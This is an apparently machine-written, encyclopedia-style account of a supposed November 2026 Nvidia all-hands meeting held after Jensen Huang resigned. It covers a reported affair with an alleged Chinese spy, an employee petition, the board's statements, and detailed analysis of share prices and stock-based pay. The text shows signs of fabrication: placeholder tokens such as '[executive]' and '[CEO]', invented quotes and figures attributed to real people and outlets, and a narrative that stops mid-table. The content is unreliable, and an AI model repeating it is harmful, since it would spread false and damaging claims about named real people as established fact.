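# Nvidia's first all-hands meeting after Jensen Huang's resignation, November 2026

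## Huang's resignation and the six days before the meeting

On 18 November 2026 the American chip company Nvidia held its first all-hands meeting since the resignation of Jensen Huang, who had co-founded the company and run it for 33 years. Every employee could attend in person or by video. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, led the meeting as interim chief executive, a post she was to hold until the board found a permanent successor. She promised staff early pay rises and extra shares. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*).

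### The company and its leaders

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at the same time. It first sold them for video games, but they also proved well suited to training and running AI models. Sales to data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, brought in about 93% of revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Lake (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Nvidia staff wait 6 days for an all-hands after Jensen Huang's exit* that the company's market value topped $5 trillion at its peak.

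Huang had been Nvidia's only chief executive. Kress had been his chief financial officer since September 2013, after nearly 25 years in finance jobs at technology companies including Cisco and Microsoft. When Nvidia announced her appointment, it said she would keep the finance post and the board would consider internal and external candidates for permanent chief executive.

The same announcement named Harvey Jones as the board's first chair. Jones once ran Synopsys, which sells software for designing chips, and is now a managing partner at the investment firm Square Wave Ventures. He had sat on Nvidia's board since 1993, the year the company was founded, according to *An Extraordinarily Difficult Period* (Kanchwala, 2026) in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal.

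### Why Huang left

News reports about Huang's private life made the trouble public in early November. The most important concerned a relationship with a technology executive "reportedly believed by U.S. officials to be a Chinese spy", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026). The allegation is secondhand, a belief that reporters attributed to officials. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, December 2026). The New York Times also reported a relationship with an Nvidia executive. Lake wrote that the company had not publicly addressed that report as of 12 November.

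On Sunday 8 November Huang emailed all employees, and Nvidia published the email as *A Message to Our Company*. In it he admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife, apologised to his family and colleagues, and wrote that he was "fully committed to NVIDIA". He identified nobody, and on the national security concerns he wrote only that the board had opened an investigation, which he supported and would cooperate with. Several outlets, including Fortune and the Free Press Journal, later wrote that he had admitted an affair with an alleged spy, but the email contains no such admission.

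In its own statement that day, Nvidia's board said that a committee of independent directors, assisted by outside lawyers, would oversee an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. The board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets, and that it had confidence in Huang. Two days later Nvidia named Joon H. Kim as the investigator, working with his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. Kim is a former acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York (the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan). The investigators had published no conclusions by the time staff met on 18 November.

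Lake relayed a report by the news site Semafor that several Justice Department investigations could involve Nvidia. Semafor cited two administration officials and had found no sign that the department then intended criminal charges against the company or Huang. Nvidia has also created a standing board committee to oversee national security policy and compliance with export controls, the US rules on which chips it may sell abroad.

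The board declared its confidence in Huang on the Sunday and accepted his resignation on the Wednesday, 11 November. The public and most employees learned of it the next morning, and some accounts give the 12th as the date he left. Companies listed in the United States must file a notice called Form 8-K when something important happens, such as the departure of a chief executive. According to the summary of Nvidia's form in secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO; CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO* (2026), the board accepted the resignation with effect from 11 November, and the company filed the notice at 8:52 am Eastern time on the 12th. The later date comes from Nvidia's press release of 12 November, which described the resignation as "effective immediately".

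EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026) noted that Nvidia gave no reason at the time. The announcement also included no comment from Huang, and the lack of explanation left room for different descriptions of his departure. Nvidia has always called it a resignation, while much of the press called it an ouster. Fortune used both terms, with Lake describing a resignation in an article whose URL contains "ouster".

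Huang formally resigned, and Nvidia announced no dismissal, but there are signs that the board pressed him to leave. It accepted his resignation after raising concerns about his conduct and candour, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang talks succession, Trump, and therapy in his first all-hands meeting* (2026). Three days before resigning, Huang had told staff that he would work to earn back their confidence, and six days after resigning, he said publicly that he was willing to return. People who leave a job entirely by choice seldom do that. It is unclear how hard the directors pressed him or whether they gave him an alternative.

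### Two emails and a six-day wait

Employees received two emails about the change, and Kanchwala published both. The first came from Jones, with the subject line "Statement from NVIDIA Board Chair". He told staff that Huang had resigned as chief executive and as a director, that the board had asked Kress to step in while it searched for a successor, and that it had full confidence in her. He called her a key architect of the company's growth and praised what Nvidia had built under Huang.

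Kress followed with a shorter and warmer message. She acknowledged "an extraordinarily difficult period", thanked employees for their resilience and called them the company's greatest strength. She also said they would hear more from the leadership in the coming days, and that the company would hold a meeting on 18 November at 9 am Pacific time.

Neither email mentioned the allegations, and [executive] did not tell staff why [CEO] had left. The company's messages that week said only that he had apologised for an affair, that the board had backed him, and that he had then left. Employees' first chance to ask the new leadership what had changed was almost a week away.

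Several communications experts told Fortune that six days was too long to leave a shaken workforce waiting. One communications executive thought Kress should have spoken sooner, even though she might not yet have had everything settled. News about Huang was coming out daily, and employees who hear nothing from their managers will get their information from reporters and from one another. By the time of the meeting, they had also seen a public campaign for Huang's return take shape.

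However, Kress seems to have kept to Nvidia's usual schedule rather than chosen to wait six days. Nvidia customarily gathers its staff on the morning after it publishes quarterly results, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达临时CEO，承诺提前加薪安抚员工* (2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on the Financial Times, CNBC and Bloomberg. The company had scheduled those results for 17 November before the scandal broke, so staff would have expected a meeting on the 18th whoever was in charge. The announcement came on a Thursday and the meeting on the following Wednesday, with only three full working days between them.

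The custom explains the date, but it doesn't really address the experts' point. A routine for reviewing a normal quarter may not suit the week in which a company loses its founder, and the custom didn't prevent Kress from calling a short extra meeting on the Thursday or Friday. She might have had little to tell people, since an executive speaking just before results has to avoid unpublished figures, and the board's lawyers would probably not have let her discuss the investigation. But the experts were asking for an early appearance more than a full account, and an email is a poor substitute for that.

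Keeping to the calendar also meant that investors would hear from the new leadership before employees did, a drawback that was perhaps harder to foresee on 12 November.

### The earnings call of 17 November

Nvidia published its results on the afternoon of Tuesday 17 November. Its earnings call, in which executives take questions from financial analysts each quarter, then began at 2 pm Pacific time, 19 hours before the all-hands meeting.

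Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. Data centre revenue was $107.6 billion. Net income was $65.3 billion, up from $31.9 billion a year earlier. Xinhua reported that the company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) said the same day that the results were better than expected.

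The results could give staff only limited comfort, because the quarter had closed on 25 October, more than two weeks before Huang resigned. The technology analyst Kerravala (2026) makes this point in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* and puts more weight on the forecasts, since management raised its expected growth for the 2028 financial year from 70% to roughly 75%. The forecasts are better evidence, but they also relied on Huang's work. Kress told analysts that Nvidia already had supply agreements through the end of the decade and products planned into 2028, all of which dated from his time in charge. Kerravala concludes that Nvidia showed it could carry on without its founder for now, but had yet to show who would set its direction. *英伟达财报电话会* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese report on the call, listed new US export rules and pressure on profit margins as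 concerns alongside the upheaval in leadership.

Kress played down the change of leadership, describing the past month as "business as usual" and saying that customers, suppliers and partners fully supported the company.

Jones gave investors the explanation that his email to staff had left out. He said Huang had resigned after personal behaviour came to light that was "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct" and out of keeping with its standards and culture. Jones did not accuse Huang of endangering national security, which fits the board's statement of 8 November that it had no reason to think anyone had compromised secrets. He did not specify the behaviour, and he declined to take questions about the circumstances or the investigation.

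Hours earlier, in his first public statement since resigning, Huang had said he would be willing to come back. Jones replied that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He took that firm position publicly while Kim's investigation was still open, and it lasted six days. For employees who wanted Huang back, the board had apparently settled the biggest question about the company's future the afternoon before they could ask anyone about it.

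Kress was more candid than in the rest of her remarks when an analyst asked about employee retention. She acknowledged that "there are diverse opinions" among employees but insisted that they were committed to doing their life's work at Nvidia. According to 凤凰网's fuller account, she was referring to disagreement over who should succeed Huang, and she also promised that the company would look after its people during the transition and keep things stable enough for them to work. She did not say on the call what looking after them would involve.

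## What staff said and did before the meeting

Kress understated the disagreement when she told analysts that employees held "diverse opinions". Between 12 and 17 November, staff pleaded for Huang on an internal forum and on social media, and one manager warned the directors in writing that valuable people might leave. Thousands of people calling themselves Nvidia employees also signed a public petition for his return. Nearly everything that reached the press favoured Huang, but his critics had nothing comparable to the petition, so the volume of support is weak evidence of what most staff thought and even weaker evidence of how many were prepared to quit.

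### The suggestion-box post

By 13 November, employees had added more than 1,600 comments to a post about Huang in an internal "suggestion box", many of them calling for his return, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments*. Lilly was relaying an article in Wired, which had reviewed internal correspondence. Many employees asked the board to consider the staff's collective feeling before deciding Huang's future.

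The post went up before Huang resigned, so some of the comments may date from when he was still chief executive. Those commenters would have been asking the board to keep him, which is a milder request than asking it to reverse itself.

It is also unclear how one-sided the comments were. Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026) quotes Wired as writing of "some" employees. Kanchwala wrote in *Nvidia Employees Demand Jensen Huang's Return As CEO Hours After Resignation* that the comments mostly favoured his return, but gave no tally. Supporters had a slogan, "Bring Back the Boss", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia staff push board to reinstate Jensen Huang following resignation*.

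The comments on the post almost certainly came from employees, since outsiders can't normally write on a company's internal forum. But one person can comment many times, and even if all 1,600 comments came from different people, those people would make up less than 4% of a workforce of about 42,000. If the comments carried names, as they usually do on such forums, anyone who was glad to see Huang go had a good reason to keep quiet.

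Kanchwala also reported that employees wanted transparency about Huang's sudden exit. Even someone who thought he should go could want to know why he left.

### Employees who spoke publicly

A few employees posted their views on social media under their own names. Nik Spirin, an AI engineer at Nvidia, wrote that Huang cared about developers and valued half-formed research ideas, and called him the soul and brain of the company. The tribute appears sincere and does not mention leaving. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 took the quotation from the New York Times.

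Darrel Dai, a robotics research engineer, went further and announced on X that he had decided to leave. He admired Huang's willingness to invest in a future that was not yet obvious. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang’s exit*, published on 15 November, reported that he was leaving because of the lack of transparency about Huang's exit. Dai wanted to know exactly why Huang had resigned. The partial explanation that Jones gave investors two days later might not have satisfied him.

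Dai's announcement is stronger evidence than any comment or signature, because resigning means giving up a job. But Dai is only one engineer, and large companies lose people every week for many reasons. A public resignation during a scandal also gets more attention than an ordinary one.

### The "Stand with Jensen" petition

The largest numbers came from the website Stand with Jensen, which carried an open letter to the board and a running count of signatures. The organisers described themselves as current and former employees, partners and shareholders, but did not give their names. They said neither Nvidia nor Huang had endorsed the campaign.

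The organisers mainly asked the board to reinstate Huang while an independent investigation established the facts, unless it could show that his departure was in Nvidia's best interests. According to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026), they also wanted the board to disclose the investigation's scope, independence and expected timetable, let Huang respond before any final decision, and explain its concerns and the evidence for them. They wrote that nobody had shown them evidence that the woman in question worked for a foreign intelligence service, and that "suspicion or association alone" was not enough to end his leadership.

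Some signers presumably wanted Huang in charge whatever the investigators found. Others may have wanted a fair procedure and been willing to accept his removal if it led to that. The organisers wrote that 33 years of leadership did not put anyone above accountability.

The campaign sorted its signers into four classes, and the fullest breakdown comes from early on 15 November, in The New Indian Express' *Over 132,000 sign petition demanding Jensen Huang’s reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026):

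| How signers described themselves | Signatures | Share of all signers |
|---|---|---|
| Current Nvidia employees | 6,667 | 5.0% |
| Former Nvidia employees | 1,251 | 0.9% |
| Shareholders | 72,265 | 54.2% |
| Other supporters | 53,143 | 39.9% |
| Total | 133,326 | 100% |

About 19 in 20 signers did not claim to work at Nvidia. More than half were shareholders. The well-known signers, including Elon Musk, Epic Games chief executive Tim Sweeney and YouTube co-founder Steve Chen, also came from outside the company. Musk wrote on 14 November that many of Huang's deals with suppliers rested on a handshake and that Nvidia would lose some of them with his departure.

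By that Sunday evening, Evertiq reported, the petition had more than 150,000 signatures, and more than 7,500 signatories described themselves as current employees. The total reached 175,000 on the 16th, according to TechRadar's *'Stand with Jensen' petition calling for return of Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. By the 17th it was above 192,000, according to Коммерсантъ's *Директор Nvidia Халил* (2026), a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The employee count is the figure relevant to the mood inside Nvidia, though headlines used the totals.

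The campaign estimated that about 18% of Nvidia's staff had signed, which matches 7,500 signatures from a workforce of roughly 42,000. If the figure is right, more than one in six employees had signed in open dissent within days of the resignation, just after the board made its decision.

Nobody outside the campaign could check the figure of 7,500 employees. Signers chose their own class and job title, which the campaign had not verified, according to the site. Anyone could register as an employee to help Huang's cause or to make mischief. If a third of the 7,500 were not employees, the share would fall to about 12%.

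The count might also understate support among employees. The four classes add up to the total, which suggests that the campaign put each signer in only one, and employees who own Nvidia shares could have registered as shareholders. Others may have fully agreed but not wanted their names on a public list addressed to their employer's directors. More than 80% of the workforce had not signed as employees, but this does not mean that they were opponents.

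### The letter to the board

On 17 November the Wall Street Journal broke the news that Nader Khalil, a director of developer technology at Nvidia (a management post, not a board seat), had written to Huang's roughly 60 direct reports and the ten board members. His letter warned them of what might follow if Huang did not return. The article, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *Nvidia Board Warned of ‘Irreplaceable’ Talent Loss in Employee Letter* (2026), described the letter as an escalation of the internal push for Huang.

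Khalil's warning that "talent at Nvidia is now contemplating departing" made the headlines, and Borja (2026), in *Nvidia employee warns of 'irreplaceable' talent exodus if Jensen Huang not reinstated*, quoted it alongside the word "irreplaceable". According to Коммерсантъ, Khalil wanted Huang in particular, arguing that his relationships around the world are a strategic advantage for Nvidia, that he is uniquely qualified, and that his leadership is critical to keeping US dominance in AI. 凤凰网 reports that Khalil also considered Huang hard to replace in technical strategy, running the organisation and its culture.

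Khalil's letter is serious evidence in some respects. It went to Huang's direct reports, who run the teams the talent would leave and could have contradicted an invented claim. Khalil also took a personal risk by writing to the entire board to oppose its decision. The claim is plausible too, because many employees said they had joined Nvidia and stayed because of Huang and the culture he built, according to the Wall Street Journal reporting that Коммерсантъ summarised.

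Even so, it is one person's account of what other people were thinking. Khalil wanted a particular outcome, and the prospect of losing key engineers was probably the strongest argument for persuading the directors. The published passages include no names or numbers. "Contemplating" is also a weak word, since many employees will think about leaving after a shock like this, and most of them will still be there a year later.

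凤凰网 noted on 18 November that there was no evidence of a wave of departures. It reported Khalil's warning alongside Kress's assurance to analysts that the product plan was on schedule, with Vera Rubin Ultra due in 2027 and a new GPU design, Feynman, in 2028. That assurance doesn't really answer Khalil's warning, because chips take years to design. Much of the work on a product due next year is already complete, and losing senior designers in November 2026 would mostly affect later generations.

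### Staff who did not want Huang back

According to 凤凰网, The New York Times reported that some employees looked forward to a new phase without Huang. Three current and former employees told the newspaper that Huang had alienated some colleagues over the past year through his political relationship with President Trump and his stance on AI safety evaluations, which test whether an AI model could do serious harm. 凤凰网 gave no details of that stance.

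Both complaints are older than the scandal and have nothing to do with it. The petition's organisers treated the question as one of evidence and due process, so if investigators had cleared Huang completely, they would have met the organisers' main concern but left these employees as unhappy as before. *‘I own my mistakes’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump said on Monday 16 November that he would not mind Huang coming back. This was unlikely to reassure people who disliked Huang's closeness to the president, and may have made things worse for them.

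Three people is a tiny sample, and at least one of them no longer worked at Nvidia. Like Khalil, they were describing how colleagues felt. Those colleagues could feel alienated from Huang without wanting him to leave. An engineer might dislike his politics and still think that nobody else could run the company.

But three critics against 7,500 signers is poor evidence that hardly anyone opposed Huang, because a website counted the signers while the critics had to find a reporter. Critics also took a greater risk by speaking. Prominent investors and executives were campaigning for Huang's return, and an employee who publicly opposed it could have ended up working for him again. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* included the caveat that not all Nvidia staff supported a return. Nobody published a survey of employees that week,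 so the size of the opposition is unknown. Based on the reports, I think it was a minority, but the evidence is thin.

### Huang's public letter of 17 November

Staff who wanted Huang back could not be sure until the Tuesday that he wanted to return. He confirmed it a few hours before Nvidia published its results, in a written statement he gave to CNBC and the Wall Street Journal and posted on X, according to Gooding's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Staff Want Him Back* and Digital Journal's *Huang says willing to return as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

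Huang apologised to the directors for the problems he had caused them and promised to cooperate with their investigation. He admitted that he "did not live up to the standards expected of everyone at NVIDIA". He recalled coming to the United States 53 years earlier, called becoming a citizen one of the proudest moments of his life, and described the company as his life's work. He said he would be "honored to answer these calls and return as CEO" if the board decided that his return was best for shareholders, employees, the company and America.

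Huang wrote that he had seen an outpouring of calls from staff, investors, partners and customers since his departure, and that many people were still contacting him directly. He was using the unrest to argue for his own reinstatement, so he had good reason to emphasise the employees who missed him and leave out those who didn't. His description may still be accurate, and the suggestion-box comments are consistent with it.

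The letter must have changed the question facing staff, since Huang's return was now a concrete offer that the board could accept or refuse. It gave his supporters something definite to press for and his critics a reason to worry that his departure might not last. Beyond that, there is very little evidence of how it affected staff. The petition's growth can't be credited to the letter, because Коммерсантъ published the figure of 192,000 about three hours before Constantin's article on Huang's offer appeared. The board turned him down that same afternoon, so employees had only a few hours to think of the offer as open.

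### Wanting Huang back and threatening to leave

Many people compared the episode with events at OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. Altman returned to his job within a week.

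The reports mention no group of Nvidia employees who told the board that week that they would resign if Huang stayed away. The petition's organisers listed requests without threatening to quit, and the commenters in the suggestion box asked the board to listen. Khalil warned that other people might leave. Dai announced a decision that was already made and set no condition for reversing it.

More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed an explicit threat, whereas at most about 18% of Nvidia's signed a request, by an unverified count. Microsoft had also offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees. Nvidia has more than 50 times as many people, and no competitor could have hired them all at once, so an engineer who wanted to leave over Huang would have had to leave alone, as Dai did.

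## How Nvidia pays its staff and what the falling share price did

Nvidia pays its staff partly in shares that they receive only if they stay, so an engineer who quit over Huang's resignation would have forfeited some of them. By the day of the all-hands meeting, the shares had fallen more than a third from their peak, with most of the loss coming before Huang resigned. Older grants were still worth far more than when Nvidia awarded them. Employees whose grants dated from 2026 were the clearest losers.

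### Salary, RSUs and the share purchase plan

Nvidia pays its employees a cash salary and shares. Once a year, managers assess each person's performance and the company adjusts pay. In its sustainability report for fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026, Nvidia wrote that rises in cash pay depend on the role, pay growth in the wider market and individual performance.

Most of the shares come as restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise to give an employee one share on a later date if they still work at the company, and it vests when the share becomes the employee's own. Nvidia's RSUs generally vest over four years, according to *Stock-Based Compensation*, edgar.tools' copy of the note on share-based pay in Nvidia's annual report.

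An engineer who receives 400 units that vest in four equal yearly parts owns 100 shares after a year and would lose the other 300 units by resigning then. If each annual pay review brings a new grant, the grants overlap and the engineer always has unvested units to lose.

Nvidia fixes the number of stock units when it grants them, so their dollar value moves with the share price. For years staff gained greatly from this. Units that vested in fiscal 2026 were worth an average of $39.14 each at grant and about $152 each when they vested. In total, employees received shares worth $22.2 billion from grants that Nvidia had valued at about $5.7 billion. That is an average of more than $500,000 per employee, although large awards to senior people probably pull it well above what a typical employee received. Nvidia also withholds more than a third of vesting shares to cover tax.

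The month of Nvidia's annual review is unclear. The sustainability report describes it only as yearly, while 凤凰网 reported that the early rises Kress promised for December would come several months ahead of the usual cycle. Nvidia granted 49 million awards in the six months to 26 July 2026, compared with 70 million in the whole previous fiscal year. The reported timing of the rises and the number of awards are both consistent with a main round of grants in the spring or early summer.

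Employees can also buy shares at a discount through the employee share purchase plan, using up to 25% of their earnings. Each offering lasts about two years and has a purchase date every six months. The price is 85% of the share price at the start of the offering or on the purchase date, whichever is lower. If the shares start at $100 and rise to $140, the employee pays $85 and immediately gains 65%. If they fall to $63, the employee pays $53.55 and still gains about 18%. The plan therefore reduces the effect of a fall on employees who are about to buy, but does not protect the value of shares they bought earlier and kept.

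### How much of the pay is in shares

Share-based pay cost Nvidia $6.39 billion in fiscal 2026, up from $4.74 billion the year before. The 2026 figure averages about $152,000 for each of its 42,000 employees. The cost was $2.03 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, about three quarters of it for research and development staff (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia calculates these costs from the share price when it makes each grant, so a later fall hardly changes them but reduces the value of employees' shares.

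Nvidia has called share-based pay a "foundational component" of its compensation. Since the start of fiscal 2027 it has deducted the cost from its adjusted profit figures, which many technology companies do not do.

At the end of July, employees held 168 million unvested awards, an average of 4,000 each. Some were performance stock units, which pay out only if the company meets set targets. These were still the latest figures when staff met in November. Nvidia normally files its detailed quarterly report on the day it announces results, but it postponed this one, which was due by 4 December, according to footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026).

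### How far the shares fell

Nvidia's shares had fallen about 13% since the news of Huang's resignation and were 37% below their 52-week high, according to the 凤凰网 article, published on 19 November China time.

The 13% drop roughly matches the prices other outlets printed. The Bull's *Nvidia Stock Down 12% as Jensen Huang Resigns Today* (2026) gave $152.84 shortly before regular trading opened in New York on 12 November. A 12% drop to that price implies a previous close of about $174, and a 13% drop from $174 gives $151. InTickers' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Stock Analysis*, dated 20 November, gave $145.98, which is 16% below $174.

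The 37% fall is harder to check. If it is right and the shares stood at $151, the high was about $240. At that price, Nvidia's 24.1 billion shares would have been worth about $5.8 trillion, which is consistent with Lake's statement that the company's value topped $5 trillion at the peak. Nvidia paid an average of about $209 when it bought back shares between late April and late July, so a record of $240 in October is plausible. These figures don't confirm the exact percentage.

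The resignation explains only part of the fall. EconoTimes noted in *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) that the shares had already dropped from their October record, which made it hard to separate the effect of the leadership change from wider worries about the value of AI companies. In *What Nvidia's share price could look like without Jensen Huang*, Cameron (2026) put the loss of market value since October at more than $1 trillion and linked it partly to a general sell-off in technology shares around the midterm elections. But Cameron also wrote that the first report about Huang's relationship appeared in October, so the scandal may have contributed to the earlier losses.

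In the week of the resignation, Nvidia's shares fell 12.75% over the five trading days to 13 November while the S&P 500 and Nasdaq indexes rose, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). A general sell-off can't account for that drop. The shares lost another 2.6% in early trading the following Monday, but shares in other AI companies fell too, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia shares fall again after Jensen Huang’s resignation* (2026).

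The quarterly results brought only a brief recovery in the share price. *Nvidia Q3 results beat expectations amid leadership concerns* (Shoffman, 2026) reported a rise of almost 5% overnight. The shares closed nearly 3% down on 18 November, a few hours after the all-hands meeting.

### A worked example

Suppose an employee has 300 unvested RSUs and the shares peaked at $100. If the price has fallen 37% from that peak, to $63, and 13% since the resignation, it was about $72.40 just before the resignation ($63 divided by 0.87).

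| Moment | Share price | Value of 300 unvested RSUs |
|---|---|---|
| 52-week high | $100 | $30,000 |
| Just before the resignation | $72.40 | $21,720 |
| Around the all-hands meeting | $63 | $18,900 |

The employee has lost $11,100 on paper. About $8,280 of that loss came before Huang resigned, when the shares were already about 28% below their high. The other $2,820 or so, roughly a quarter of the total, came afterwards.

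At $63 a share, an employee would need about 176 more units, an increase of 59%, to make up the whole loss. That percentage is larger than the 37% fall because each new unit is also worth only $63. Making up only the loss since the resignation would take about 45 more units, or 15%. An additional grant could look generous or inadequate depending on which loss an employee expected it to cover.

### Old grants and new ones

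Measuring the fall from the peak share price exaggerates the harm to long-serving staff. Nobody promised them $100 a share in the example, or $240 in reality. Nvidia's filings show that their RSUs were granted when the shares were much cheaper. The last column compares the average value at grant with a price of $150, close to the share price in the days around the meeting.

| When Nvidia made the grants | Awards granted | Average value at grant | Change at $150 |
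|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 (to January 2024) | 140 million | $37.41 | +301% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 89 million | $87.99 | +70% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 70 million | $133.97 | +12% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 (to July 2026) | 49 million | $183.74 | −18% |

Awards still unvested in July were worth an average of $120.41 a share when Nvidia granted them. Even after the share price fell to $150, they were worth about a quarter more than that.

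Two hypothetical employees each accepted grants worth $50,000 for every year of vesting. The first received the grant in fiscal 2024 at that year's average share price, and the final year's portion is about 1,340 shares. Those shares would have been worth roughly $320,000 at a high of $240 and about $200,000 at $150. The second joined near the October record and is due about 208 shares a year, worth some $31,000 at $150. The first employee has lost far more on paper but is still due about four times the amount originally offered for the year. The second will receive less than two thirds of that amount unless the price recovers.

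The employees most exposed to the falling share price were those who had joined, or received most of their unvested shares, in 2026, especially those with grants from around the October peak. They had no older grants made at lower share prices to offset the fall. Nvidia hired about 6,000 people in fiscal 2026, but many of them started when the shares were below $150, so it is unclear how many held shares worth less than when they were granted.

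Veterans could still reasonably feel poorer. People take on mortgages and school fees based on what their shares are worth at the time, and few would take comfort from a comparison with the 2023 price. Employees who had kept their vested shares also lost savings. The United States taxes RSUs on their value on the day they vest, so anyone whose shares vested near the peak owes tax on that value even if the price has since fallen.

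As the share price climbed, Nvidia granted awards with a higher total value each year but fewer units. Long-serving staff will therefore also see their pay fall sharply when the large grants of fiscal 2024, made at a lower share price, finish vesting, unless new grants fill the gap. This would have happened even at a steady share price, but the fall in November brought some of the drop forward.

### How unvested shares hold people

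Nvidia wrote in the sustainability report that it believes RSUs promote retention. They do this by making it expensive to leave. The employee in the worked example would give up $30,000 by resigning when the shares are at $100, and a rival trying to hire them would probably have to offer at least that much in shares or cash. At $63, the employee would give up $18,900, so the rival could match the loss for 37% less.

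The rival can also offer a full-value package, because companies commonly set a new employee's grant in dollars and convert it into shares at a recent price. Colleagues who stay at Nvidia hold units that have lost value. Someone Nvidia hired in October could do better by resigning and being rehired, if Nvidia allowed it.

A low share price can also persuade people to stay. An engineer who expects the shares to recover would lose that gain, as well as their current value, by leaving. Many of Huang's supporters might have stayed for this reason if they thought the board would eventually bring him back, but those who believed Nvidia could not thrive without him had reason to leave sooner. The wider sell-off in AI shares may also have made some rivals' stock less attractive.

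Unvested stock's hold on employees was already weakening before November because they had fewer awards left to vest. The number fell from 274 million in January 2025 to 189 million a year later and 168 million by July 2026, a drop of 39% in 18 months, even though Nvidia was hiring thousands of people. The rising share price had compensated for the smaller number of awards, but once the price fell, both weakened the company's hold on its staff.

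Long-serving staff have less financial reason to stay than these sums suggest. Someone who has already collected several years of shares at four times their original value may be able to afford to give up the rest. This is probably true of many of the senior engineers whom Khalil called irreplaceable. They had the least reason to complain about the share price, but were perhaps the most able to leave over something else.

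### Turnover and signs of departures

Few people were leaving Nvidia before the scandal. Turnover, the share of employees who leave in a year, was 3.7% in fiscal 2026, up from 2.5% the year before. Nvidia puts the technology industry average at 21.9%. In a workforce of 42,000, Nvidia's rate means about 1,550 departures a year, or 30 a week, so Dai's public resignation would not stand out in the total.

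凤凰网 attributed the low turnover largely to Huang's standing among employees, but the soaring share price could also explain it. Huang ran the company throughout the boom, so the turnover figures don't show whether employees stayed out of loyalty to him or for the financial reward. By November 2026 Huang had resigned and the share price had fallen, so employees had reason to question both motives for staying.

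There is one sign that departures had increased earlier in the year. Employees lose their unvested awards when they leave, and Nvidia reported 7 million awards cancelled or forfeited in the first six months of fiscal 2027, compared with 9 million in all of fiscal 2026. Relative to the awards outstanding, the pace had roughly doubled. The company rounds these figures to the nearest million and includes cancelled performance awards, so a few senior departures or missed targets could explain much of the increase. Still, the increase came months before anyone outside the company was discussing Huang's future.

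There is much less evidence from after the resignation. 凤凰网 named nobody who had left and no rival making offers. That is weak evidence of calm, because most people need more than six days to interview elsewhere, negotiate an offer and resign, and companies rarely announce whom they are trying to recruit.

Nvidia's published turnover figures run to January 2026. The October quarter ended before Huang resigned, so the company's report for that quarter can't cover the period after his resignation. Nvidia's first count of forfeited awards that includes that period will be in its annual report for the year ending on 31 January 2027.

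## What was said at the meeting

Nvidia held the all-hands meeting at its headquarters in Santa Clara, California, and streamed it live to staff elsewhere. For just under an hour, executives assured employees that the company's strategy, products and supplier relationships would stay the same. Kress promised early pay rises and extra equity, and Jones repeated that Huang would not return as chief executive. The executives said much less about why he had left.

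Kress's email of 12 November had pointed towards this emphasis. In it she promised staff news about the company's future but no account of the previous few weeks, according to 권 (2026), *엔비디아 임시 CEO "지금 극도로 힘든 시기"…18일 전사회의 소집*. The meeting started at 9 am in California, when it was 2 am on Thursday in Seoul and 1 am in Taipei.

### Where the accounts come from

Business Insider obtained a recording of the meeting, according to *輝達全員會議曝光！12月提前加薪發股票 接班危機下仍要擴張AI版圖* (曾, 2026), a Taiwanese article that relays its report. The New York Times reviewed video of the live stream. 凤凰网 relayed the Times's account in Chinese, and The Korea Daily relayed it in English in *Nvidia — First All-Hands Meeting Confirms Post-Jensen Huang Strategy* (2026). CNBC relied on people who attended.

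The first two accounts deserve the most weight because a recording is better evidence of what an executive said than an attendee's memory. But journalists still chose which remarks to print. The relayed reports also involve translation, since 凤凰网 turned English speech into Chinese and The Korea Daily's article has a Korean original. Both reports convey the speakers' meaning fairly well, but they are unreliable for exact wording. Where they agree, neither independently confirms the other, because both drew on the same newspaper.

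Details in The Korea Daily need particular caution because the paper misspells Kress's name in a photo caption and reports that Huang admitted an affair with a woman it names, although his email to staff named no one.

曾 says the meeting lasted about 50 minutes, while 凤凰网 and the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES (2026), in *NVIDIA哪些高層現身全員大會？*, say it lasted nearly an hour. A meeting of 50-odd minutes would fit all three accounts.

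### Speakers and running order

Nine people made remarks that reached the press:

| Speaker | Position | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Colette Kress | Interim chief executive and chief financial officer | Continuity, pay, closing appeal for unity |
| Harvey Jones | Chair of the board | Huang's departure and the search for a successor |
| Chris Malachowsky | Co-founder | The company's founding values |
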